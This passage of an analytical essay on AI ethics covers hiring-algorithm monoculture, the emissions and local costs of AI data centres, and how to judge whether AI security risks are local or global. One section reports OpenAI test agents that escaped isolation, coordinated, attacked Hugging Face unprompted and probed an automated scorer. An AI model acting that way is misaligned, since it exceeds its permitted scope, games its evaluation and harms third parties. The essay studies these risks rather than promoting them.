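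The study has no data on who got an interview or a job, or on whether the people rejected would have been good at the work. It covers only one vendor, whose games may produce different results from a tool that reads CVs. Its records stop in 2022, before language models became common in hiring.

### Different language models, similar mistakes

Employers can reduce the problem by choosing different models from their competitors, but by less than one would expect, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company were more alike, but so were more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

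The researchers then had 20 models from five companies rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. They used the ratings to simulate a market in which up to 20 firms advertise the same job and each interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using various models, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

If the firms had chosen independently, each applicant would have had a 75% chance of missing out at each firm and a 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, chance of missing out at all 20. If every firm had used one model, all 20 would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would have got no interviews. Five independent firms would have left out 24% of applicants and six would have left out 18%, so the actual result means that the 20 firms together gave applicants about as many real chances as five or six independent ones.

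The 0.3% is not a target, because firms that choose independently in this simulation choose at random, which is a poor way to hire. Some CVs were unsuitable for the job, and Kim and colleagues accept that excluding those applicants may be fine.

Bone and colleagues come closer to separating the two explanations. In their September 2026 test of ten models, a candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the models usually preferred the rival. If the models had chosen at random, they would have excluded about 1% of candidates. They excluded 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% afterward. Most of the increase probably came from the models getting better at recognising relevant skills, degrees and job histories, so they agreed more often on the stronger candidate.

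The exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across eight groups defined by race, gender and age. Age accounted for most of the difference, with an average rate of 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Qualifications cannot explain this, because each profile appeared in all eight versions with only the name and graduation date changed. The models shared a bias as well as similar assessments of who was qualified. The size of the gap in practice is uncertain, since these were short synthetic profiles and a real employer compares many candidates.

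### Whether it is wrong to reject the same people

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the danger. Manish Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that started the formal study of monoculture.

Their main argument is that sharing an algorithm does not change how many people end up without a job. If 100 people want 90 jobs, one at each of 90 firms, ten will miss out either way. With a shared ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all. With separate rankings, the ten left out would probably be different people. Someone could even come second in all 90 rankings and still not get a job, if each firm had a different favourite.

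Simulations by Kim and colleagues give this view some support. They matched 60 applicants to 30 firms with one job each. When every firm used the same model, the people who were hired got employers they preferred, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the reward for applying widely, which would put people who don't have time to send many applications at less of a disadvantage. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

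The arithmetic is right, so the 20% in the interview simulation should not be read as extra unemployment. The argument is less convincing for loans. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending by arguing that lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend, but a lender that approves everyone below a certain risk of default has no fixed number of loans to make. If all lenders make the same error about a creditworthy borrower, that borrower may go without a loan that one of them would otherwise have made.

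Even when the number of jobs is fixed, it matters who gets them. If the people rejected everywhere are poor matches for the jobs, it is hard to see what is wrong with rejecting them. If twenty hospitals turn down a would-be surgeon who has no medical degree, all of them have decided correctly. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that better-qualified candidates have stronger claims to a job, and that fairness may require only giving the job to those with the strongest claims.

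The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who also worked on the pymetrics study, argues instead that people whom a system excludes everywhere could reasonably reject it if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer. She prefers that each firm add some randomness to its screening, so that more people reach a human reader at least once. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a human reader is of little use to someone who still doesn't get the job.

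Their defence depends on the tools recognising a good match, and the evidence that they can is weak. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) tested language models on CVs with a known order of merit and found that many could not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate. *Humanless Resources?*, Privacy International's July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. The algorithm also scored generic AI-written CVs above human-written ones, although the AI versions lacked obvious information. Inconsistent scoring gives a rejected applicant another chance, but it is also a reason to doubt that the first rejection was deserved.

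Rejecting poorly matched applicants everywhere is not wrong in itself, but nobody has shown that the people these tools reject everywhere are mostly poor matches. In the study by Bone and colleagues, some of the exclusion of older candidates clearly had nothing to do with merit.

Hedden and Raghavan also think a decent shared algorithm would not leave the same people jobless year after year, because it would respond to new qualifications and recent work. The pymetrics models did not respond to either for up to 330 days, since they relied on stored gameplay. Someone who spent that time earning a professional certificate would have looked no different to any employer using the service. Almost a year is a long time for one bad result to count against an applicant, because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, long unemployment can use up savings, damage health and make later interviews less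 likely.

Hedden and Raghavan concede more about the quality of decisions. Firms that judge candidates separately have more information between them than firms that share one estimate. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, the firms that judged separately hired better people. Employers that share a system may also never discover that it underrated someone, because none of them gives that person the chance to prove it wrong. Combining all the separate judgments into one score led to even better hires, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical, since somebody would have to collect every firm's information first.

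They expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals overlook. They cite a proof that if firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is always at least half of the best possible. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. However, these results are about totals, and a market can do well in total while the same few people lose out for no good reason.

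### Whether the harm is still local

A shared screening tool makes a local harm larger without making it global. The 3.4 million people in the pymetrics data are about 0.04% of humanity, and they applied over four years, so far fewer were applying at any one time. Bommasani and colleagues call hiring algorithms a bottleneck for billions of workers. That may be true over whole working lives, but only a minority of the world's population is looking for work at any one time. Systemic rejection would be a global concern only if the same fault simultaneously shut most of the world's people out of something they needed.

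A single employer nevertheless cannot address this problem alone, because it sees only its own applicants and cannot tell whether the people it rejects are getting interviews elsewhere. Its tool might pass every test run on that employer's records while contributing to a pattern that exists only across employers.

A city has much the same difficulty on a larger scale. About 55% of pymetrics' clients were in North America, 25% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 17% in the Asia-Pacific region. London was the most common city among applicants. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but its guidance appears to let a vendor merge figures from many employers, the same calculation that hid the gaps at pymetrics.

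The vendor is better placed than any single employer, because it holds the records for all its clients and can correct a model for all of them at once. Hedden and Raghavan count this as an advantage of monoculture, since bias is easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in the interaction of many. This works only if the employers share a vendor. If they use language models from different companies, and those models happen to reject the same people, no single vendor can see the whole pattern either.

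Bommasani and colleagues want government agencies to explore using their investigative powers to get vendors' data. They warn that a vendor's market share is a poor guide to how many people its models shut out. Bone and colleagues propose that central regulators run standard audits to measure how much different firms' biases overlap. Either plan needs an authority that can demand records from companies well outside one city. To measure systemic rejection, that authority must also be able to follow the same applicant from one employer to another without exposing the applicant's identity.

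## Measuring what AI adds to climate change

No single employer has the records needed to add up rejections across employers. Carbon dioxide is much easier to add up because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. Winds mix the gas through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, and much of it stays there for centuries. Some countries suffer more because they are hotter, poorer or closer to sea level, but moving the source of the emissions would not help them.

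Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, at about 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes. Multiplying the tonnes an AI system adds by this rate gives an estimate of how much it warms the planet.

### From electricity to tonnes

Most AI runs in data centres, large buildings full of computers. A data centre's yearly emissions are:

emissions = IT energy × overhead × carbon intensity + hardware emissions

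- IT energy is the electricity that the computers use in a year.
- Overhead is the facility's total electricity use divided by the computers' use. It is above 1 because of cooling and electrical losses.
- Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity.
- Hardware emissions come from making the chips and other equipment, divided by the number of years the equipment lasts.

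Colossus 2, an AI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists it at 946 megawatts (MW) of IT power, second only to Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 MW. By comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI bases such estimates on chip counts or on the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. For Colossus 2, it also had figures from a company filing, which its *Colossus 2* (2026) compares with the cooling and turbines on site.

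The 946 MW is what the computers could draw, so the calculation needs an assumption about how hard they work. Assume an 80% load, an overhead of 1.2 and a carbon intensity of 0.4 kg per kWh:

1. 946 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours = 6.6 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) for the computers.
2. 6.6 TWh × 1.2 = 8.0 TWh for the whole facility.
3. 8.0 TWh × 0.4 kg per kWh = 3.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

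World emissions, including those from deforestation, will be about 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a page from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Colossus 2 would account for about 0.007% of that total.

Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The overhead matters less. Epoch AI usually puts it at 1.2 at peak load for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, and an overhead of 1.4 would raise the result to 3.7 million tonnes. The source of the electricity makes a far larger difference, as the next table shows for the same 8.0 TWh. The table uses round figures of 0.45 kg per kWh for gas and 0.9 for coal. For the United States and China, it uses projections for 2030 that Biswas reports in *US, China lead AI expansion*. Gas is projected to supply about 60% of the electricity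 for American AI data centres, and coal about half for Chinese ones.

| Electricity supply | kg per kWh | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly hydro, nuclear or wind | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| US in 2030, counting only the gas | 0.27 | 2.1 |
| Assumption in the example | 0.40 | 3.2 |
| China in 2030, counting only the coal | 0.45 | 3.6 |
| All coal | 0.90 | 7.2 |

Colossus 2 had no grid power in mid-2026 and ran on about 59 gas turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. Oil & Gas Watch's *Elon Musk's xAI plans massive power plant south of Memphis for supercomputer* (2026) reports that xAI plans a permanent plant in Southaven of up to 1,240 MW, which could emit over 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. That is about 0.5 kg per kWh if the plant runs at full capacity. At that rate,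 Colossus 2 would emit about 4 million tonnes a year instead of 3.2 million.

The example also leaves out emissions from making the hardware, which matter most where the electricity is clean. If these added 0.4 million tonnes a year, they would double the footprint of a data centre on a hydroelectric grid but add only an eighth to the 3.2 million.

### How much electricity AI uses

Most published estimates are based on figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and projects 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. In November 2026 the IEA gave a slightly higher 2030 figure of 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment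 By 2030* (2026).

These totals include email, video streaming and everything else data centres do. The IEA expects AI-focused centres to triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030 and to cause about 75% of the total increase. Tripling means adding twice the original amount, so those centres must have used roughly 175 to 195 TWh in 2025, a little over a third of the total. This estimate is rough because it combines two IEA reports and because some AI runs in ordinary data centres.

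The IEA's *AI and climate change* (2025) put data centres' emissions, excluding backup generators, at about 180 million tonnes a year, or 0.5% of all carbon dioxide from burning fuel. That implies about 0.43 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, so the 0.4 kg used in the Colossus example is close to typical. At that rate, AI-focused centres emitted roughly 80 million tonnes in 2025, about 0.2% of the world's fossil emissions.

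Data centres' share of emissions depends on the total used for comparison. The IEA expects them to emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035. That would be about 2% of emissions from electricity generation, but 1% of what the world emitted from all fuel in 2024. IEA analysts write in RiEnergia, an Italian energy magazine, that data centres could emit 500 million tonnes in 2035 if AI spreads faster.

### What AI might save

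AI can also reduce emissions. It can find methane leaks in satellite data, choose shorter routes for vehicles and adjust the fuel mix in cement kilns. The IEA's 2025 analysis found that better control of heating and cooling can cut a building's energy use by around 10%. If existing applications like these spread widely, they could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the IEA's estimate that this is around 5% of energy-related emissions.

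A quarter of the possible 1,400 million tonnes of savings would offset the 350 million tonnes from data centres. But the data centres are already running, while the savings depend on widespread adoption. The IEA says there is "currently no momentum" that could ensure this. Many companies lack the data, digital equipment or skilled staff.

Earlier estimates had a similar range. *The AI gambit* (Cowls, Tsamados and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 report by Microsoft and the consultancy PwC, which predicted that environmental uses of AI would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 1.5% to 4% by 2030, compared with business as usual. Cowls and colleagues wanted more evidence on how such gains compare with the emissions from AI research itself.

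Even if the savings occur, they may have little to do with the AI that uses most of the electricity. A program that adjusts a building's heating can be tiny compared with a model that generates video. The program's savings are a good reason to install heating controls, but they do not reduce the emissions from generating video.

### Why the estimates differ

Two careful analysts can estimate very different emissions for the same data centre if one uses the grid's average carbon intensity and the other uses its marginal carbon intensity. The average covers all the electricity on the grid, while the marginal figure covers only the extra electricity that power stations generate because of the data centre.

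Suppose a grid gets 60% of its electricity from sources with no emissions and 40% from gas. At the grid's average intensity of 0.18 kg per kWh, a data centre the size of Colossus 2 would emit 1.4 million tonnes a year. But if the wind farms and nuclear plants already sell everything they produce, only the gas plants can supply the extra electricity. The marginal intensity is then 0.45 kg per kWh, and the data centre would add 3.6 million tonnes a year. The average is suitable for dividing a country's existing emissions among its electricity users. Someone deciding whether to build the data centre needs the marginal figure, which may fall later if the new demand leads to new wind farms.

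Purchased certificates create a second gap. A company can buy a certificate for each megawatt-hour that a renewable plant generates, then count its own electricity as clean even if the local grid burns coal. It might report almost no emissions when a calculation based on the grid shows 3 million tonnes. The purchase reduces emissions only if it leads to renewable generation that would not otherwise have happened. A long-term contract that finances a new solar farm probably does this, but a certificate from a dam that has run for fifty years almost certainly doesn't.

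The third difference is whether to count rebound, the extra consumption that follows when something becomes cheaper or easier. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centres' consumption. Yet AI-focused centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, as more people used AI and gave it more demanding tasks. Generating video or running a model on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

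Rebound can also reduce the savings. Self-driving cars might use less fuel per kilometre but lead people to use trains and buses less. The IEA estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, while well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy consumption. These effects could roughly cancel out, so nobody can yet say with confidence whether AI will raise or lower emissions overall.

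### Who is responsible for the emissions

The computers' energy use is itself the number of calculations multiplied by the energy per calculation, so a data centre's emissions from electricity are the product of four factors. Different people control each factor, and Tamburrini divides responsibility in much the same way.

He holds AI scientists responsible for the number of calculations needed to get a result. He prefers this measure to tonnes, which depend on where and when a model runs, and to kilowatt-hours, which depend on the chips. He holds companies responsible for using the finished models, which by one estimate he cites accounts for up to 90% of their computing and energy costs for AI. Data centre operators can choose efficient equipment, and power suppliers decide how much fossil fuel to burn.

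Tamburrini worries that each group will blame the next. Scientists can say that industry wants ever more accurate models, and companies can say that their power suppliers still burn coal and gas. The owner of Colossus 2 generates its own electricity, so it has no power supplier to blame. But it also has tenants. Cleanview reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at the two Colossus sites. The owner and its tenants could each treat the emissions as the other's unless both have to report them.

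For scientists, Tamburrini suggests competitions and leaderboards that reward efficiency as well as accuracy. In a sample of 100 papers from a leading AI conference in 2019, only one measured energy use and none measured carbon. If researchers do not change voluntarily, he thinks carbon quotas might be necessary, although they would restrict research and raise the problem of how to share computing power fairly. Because large efficiency gains in 2025 came with a 50% rise in electricity use, competitions alone seem unlikely to reduce total use, but a quota would at least limit it.

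Some people think AI's share of emissions is too small to be a distinct ethical issue. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia call fears that AI could "supercharge" climate change overstated, and the arithmetic supports them. Ten years of emissions at 350 million tonnes a year would warm the planet by about 0.0016 °C, less than the 0.01 °C Bostrom gave as an example of a change nobody would notice. A tonne emitted by a data centre also does no more harm than one emitted by a cement works, so a carbon tax or a cleaner grid would deal with both.

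The objection is right about the size, and AI probably doesn't need a climate ethics of its own. But the small size does not excuse anyone from cutting the emissions, because almost any industry can be divided into parts that each look negligible. The trend also matters, because data centres are among the few sectors whose emissions are still rising. *IEA*, a Carbon Brief article by Evans (2026), summarises an IEA outlook according to which world carbon dioxide emissions might have peaked in 2025. For data centres, Biswas reports a projected increase of 70% by 2030, or very roughly 30 million tonnes more each year. CSIRO's page projects that the world's fossil emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026, about 150 million tonnes, so growth at that pace would cancel about a fifth of a similar fall.

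### The costs near a data centre

The turbines that power Colossus 2 also release pollutants that do most of their harm nearby. The 41 permanent turbines that Mississippi approved in March 2026 could emit over 1,300 tons of air pollutants a year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. Residents had already complained for months about constant noise and pollution from the site. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, cites a study that estimated $30–44 million a year in health damage from the planned turbines, some of it across the state border in North Memphis.

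Stribling reports in *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven* that a state air permit manager said modelling showed the emissions would stay within federal and state limits. Both statements could be true, since air that meets the legal standard can still make some people ill. A separate dispute concerned the turbines already running, which Mississippi exempted from permits for a year because they sat on trailers. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, says in its account of a lawsuit against xAI that 27 of them were illegal and could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

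A rough comparison shows why neighbours care more about the air pollution than the carbon emissions. If each tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, the permanent plant's 6 million tons would do about $540 million of damage a year, more than ten times the health estimate. That is about 7 cents for each person on Earth. The health damage would be $30–44 per person if shared among a million people around Memphis, and families close to the turbines would presumably bear much more.

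A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a region's customers use 10 TWh a year and pay $1 billion for the grid, or 10 cents per kWh. A data centre that adds 2 TWh and needs no new equipment would cut the charge to 8.3 cents, because the same cost is spread over more electricity. If the grid needs upgrades costing $400 million a year, the charge would rise to 11.7 cents for everyone. The IEA likewise says that prices may fall where there is spare capacity and rise where supply is tight. Regulators can protect other customers by making the data centre pay for the upgrades, but a large approved project may use less power than its developer requested, leaving it unclear who pays for the unused capacity.

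Water use depends on the cooling system. Evaporating water removes heat with little electricity, while fans and chillers use less water but usually more electricity. Colossus 2 has air-cooled equipment, which probably reduces its use of local water but increases its emissions. The effect of using a litre of water depends on where it is taken, unlike the effect of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. Taking water from a dry county in August can leave farms and households short, even if the same amount would go unnoticed elsewhere.

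Problems like these have turned many communities against data centres. The IEA reports that local resistance is growing as worries about affordability and the environment rise, and the technology news site TechSpot lists noise, water use and strain on regional power grids among the complaints. In Southaven, hundreds of people came to a hearing on the permanent turbines in February 2026. According to the NAACP, no community member spoke in favour of the draft permit, but the state's permit board approved it unanimously the next month.

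Refusing a project reduces carbon dioxide emissions only if the developer gives up or finds cleaner power. If a data centre the size of Colossus 2 moved from a grid that emits 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh to one that emits 0.45 kg, the town that refused it would have cleaner air, but global emissions would be 2 million tonnes a year higher.

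## Judging whether a security risk from AI is local or global

Most attacks harm only the people near the target or those who depend on it. A security risk from AI is therefore global only if the harm could spread from the first victims to most of humanity, as it would with a contagious disease or a nuclear war.

On this basis, Tamburrini classifies most of the ethical issues about autonomous weapons as local and AI cyberattacks on nuclear command systems as global. This may seem backwards, since a drone that hunts people is more frightening than a computer intrusion that might kill nobody.

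### Tamburrini's argument about weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Tamburrini finds three main issues in the debate about such weapons. The weapons may break the laws of war and so violate their victims' rights. When they do, it may be hard to decide which commander or official is responsible. Letting a machine choose whom to kill may also be an affront to human dignity. These issues are local because they concern the possible victims of particular attacks and the people who run the weapons.

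His case for treating cyberattacks on nuclear systems differently runs as follows:

1. Software that finds and attacks targets in computer networks by itself is also an autonomous weapon.
2. It could replace teams of skilled engineers and attack on a larger scale, faster than people can respond.
3. Its targets could include the systems with which nuclear-armed states detect attacks and pass on orders. An attack might cause a false warning, cut communications, damage the missiles or aircraft that carry the weapons, or even let someone hack a weapon.
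4. A nuclear war that began this way would threaten civilisation itself.

Tamburrini takes his definition of an autonomous weapon from a 2012 US Defense Department directive. He reads the directive as setting no explicit limit on the kind of warfare, but it excludes cyberspace systems. This hardly matters, because the concern would be global even if nobody called the software a weapon.

The concern is global because it involves nuclear war, which threatened everyone long before AI. AI changes only how likely such a war is. But if making nuclear war more likely is enough to make a concern global, drones may qualify too. Tamburrini's 2021 paper, *Digital Humanism and Global Issues in AI Ethics*, treats the whole AI arms race as a global issue, including autonomous weapons. These weapons may make wars easier to start because fewer soldiers have to fight in them. Opposing weapons may also react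 to each other unpredictably, and the fighting may become too fast for human judgement. The paper adds that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had warned extensively about such threats to peace, which is hard to reconcile with Tamburrini's later claim that the debate had basically been about local issues.

The two papers are compatible because one weapon can raise both kinds of concern. The wrong a drone does to its victims is a local concern, but the drone can also add to the risk of nuclear war, which is a global one. The 2021 paper moves too quickly from the claim that drones make war easier to the conclusion that they are a global issue, because most wars directly harm only a minority of humanity. Drones usually become a global concern the same way cyberattacks do, through nuclear escalation, but in more steps.

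### Five questions to ask

To classify a new security risk, it helps to follow the harm outward from the first incident:

1. What can the system do? A demonstrated ability is better evidence than one that somebody has only imagined.
2. Who can obtain it? A handful of governments are easier to watch than everyone with a computer.
3. By what path could the harm spread beyond the first victims?
4. How fast can defenders respond, compared with the speed at which the harm spreads?
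5. Where could it stop, even if the defenders are late?

A security concern is local if the harm has no way to reach most of humanity, however terrible it is. If the harm could reach that far, the other answers help show how likely that is.

### An autonomous drone

A drone can kill only people within its reach, and it stops when it runs out of fuel or ammunition. Its software can also make mistakes. The 2021 paper mentions a test in which an image-recognition system mistook a school bus for an ostrich. If an army put the same faulty software in thousands of drones, all of them could make the same error, much as employers that use the same screening tool can all reject the same applicant. But the victims would still be people in or near the war zone.

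AI might also reduce casualties by making weapons more precise, according to the same paper. That would be a local benefit, and it could exist alongside a greater danger of escalation.

Whether a clash between drones could cause global harm depends on who is fighting. If the drones of two nuclear-armed states began firing on each other before their commanders could intervene, the clash might grow into a nuclear war. Somebody would still have to decide to use nuclear weapons, so there would be at least one more chance to stop the escalation. A clash between two countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies would carry almost no risk of nuclear war.

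### A flaw in widely used software

A flaw in one website usually endangers only that site, but The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026) explains that a flaw in a programming language used by many websites can expose them all. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, one such language, released fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger take control of a web server.

PHP runs an estimated 69.7% of websites whose server-side language is known, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026). This figure is a poor measure of how many people an attack would affect. About three-quarters of the world's people use the internet, so an attack would have to affect roughly two-thirds of internet users to reach half of humanity. That might have happened if most PHP sites had failed together. The concern was therefore arguably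 global before the fix, although for many people the harm would have been a few days without some websites.

The event itself was much smaller. On 26 October there was no known widespread exploitation, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, but on decoy servers he deliberately made easy to attack. A security executive quoted by SC Media warned against confusing three things: many attempts, an attack that works on a particular server, and an attack that works across many different servers.

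News emerged four days later that hackers had broken into 25 servers in a campaign that began on 23 October, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). Attacks were therefore under way while the first reports were still reassuring. By mid-November there had been millions of attempts and a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the danger had been overblown, for reasons given in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). These counts are minimums, since confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later, according to a security specialist cited in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*.

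The difficulty of the attack explains the small number of victims better than fast repairs do. Servers differ, and many have built-in protections, so what worked on a decoy often failed elsewhere. Repairs were slow. Nearly a week after the fix was released, only about a quarter of the PHP services that reveal their version had installed it, and 32.5 million had not, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Version numbers can mislead, because some suppliers repair old versions without renumbering them, but the delay was clearly widespread.

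That was partly luck. SC Media reports that the security firm Trail of Bits had built a version that worked on standard set-ups, according to its chief executive. The firm kept it private, but a criminal group with the same skill would not have.

The precautions also did some harm. Many organisations took their websites offline, including Dutch hospitals, French local government offices and the Port of Rotterdam. ITPro reports that Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its guidance on the flaws. The disruption reached many countries but came nowhere near affecting most people.

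### Whether defenders can stay ahead

Defensive work with AI brought the PHP flaws to light. A developer working for the PHP Foundation had noticed signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it, and the proposed repairs might have broken existing programs. *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that the developers could not agree on a repair. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif, which had used an AI model, reported that the flaw could let an attacker take over a server. A consultant quoted by ITPro said that a person had still decided where to look.

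The work took about ten weeks from then. OpenAI helped coordinate it and committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools for organisations with few resources (MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* (2026)). But AI can also give software maintainers more work than they can handle. Since July, PHP's security team had published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

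Defenders' head start depends partly on how soon everyone else gets the same abilities. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, so its developer can't withdraw it or enforce its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate from 16 October 2026 that such models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. The best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of early spring.

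The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used different tests and earlier models than Epoch AI did, so Epoch AI's later figure does not mean that the gap has widened again. AISI's tests also had no active defenders, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out, and attacks on a guarded network are presumably harder.

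A six-month lead gives defenders ample time to make a ten-week repair, but it doesn't help with a flaw that goes unrepaired for two years. A repair can also reveal the flaw, because an attacker can study what changed. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders may have a lead of only days against such attacks.

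Some people conclude that open-weight models give attackers too much help. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports real attacks, including an automated one on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. But ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* (2026) argues that the strongest American models go to only a few hundred approved organisations, and that those who compile the lists cannot anticipate who will be attacked next. Most states and businesses may have to build their defences on open models, as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did when it was under attack (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

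Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly defenders can act on what they learn. A bank with its own security team can use a good model the same day, but a small charity whose website runs on an unsupported version of PHP can't do much with it.

### When AI agents attack without orders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. Agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them in a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them apart.

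Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to join the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, more than to steal answers.

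The direct harm was local because it fell on one company and perhaps its users. The incident matters more as evidence of what AI agents can do and how their abilities can spread. By working together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, and one agent's discovery could quickly help hundreds of others. A plan for such attacks that treats each agent as a separate intruder would overlook this cooperation.

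The agents' activity fell on 12 July, when many of their runs ended. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then, so their account is no evidence that a safeguard worked. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could at least switch them off. Agents that could keep running on machines they had broken into would be much harder to stop and might be able to reach far more victims.

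The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and looked mainly at one week of events. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The broad findings seem sound because the investigators had over a thousand transcripts, but the exact counts are estimates. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

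### An AI-assisted biological attack

Whether a biological attack could become global depends mostly on whether it uses a contagious disease. Such a disease can spread to people the attacker never came near, while a toxin harms only those exposed to it.

In the simplest model of an epidemic, each case at first infects R other people, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, then satisfies:

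z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

Setting z to one half gives R = 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. With an R of 2 and no response, about 80% of people would catch the disease. With an R of 0.8, an attack that infected 100 people would lead to about 500 cases in all before the outbreak died out. Real epidemics differ from these figures because people change their behaviour and some meet far more people than others. A disease can also affect most people without infecting them, as Covid-19 did through lockdowns and closed schools.

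Defenders therefore don't have to stop every infection. Vaccines, treatment and isolation can shrink an outbreak by bringing R below 1. The 2021 paper suggests AI could help by predicting how an infection will spread and by comparing possible drugs and public health measures. The predictions help only if governments act on them while the outbreak is small.

There is little evidence about how AI contributes to this risk. The Next Web reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, refused none of the biology tasks that could serve either medicine or harm. A user could therefore get answers, but the test does not show that those answers would enable someone without training to make a weapon, which would also take materials and laboratory skill. The concern is global because a contagious disease could spread to most of humanity, but a refusal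 test is weak evidence of how likely anyone is to start an outbreak.

### A false nuclear warning

A false warning of a nuclear attack could endanger billions of people even if it deceived only a few. Long-range missiles take about half an hour to arrive, and leaders would have less time than that to decide what to do, which is too little to wait for a software repair.

Two false alarms, neither involving AI, show that people can stop a faulty warning from escalating. In 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles because its sensors had picked up sunlight on clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would have been larger and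 reported a false alarm.

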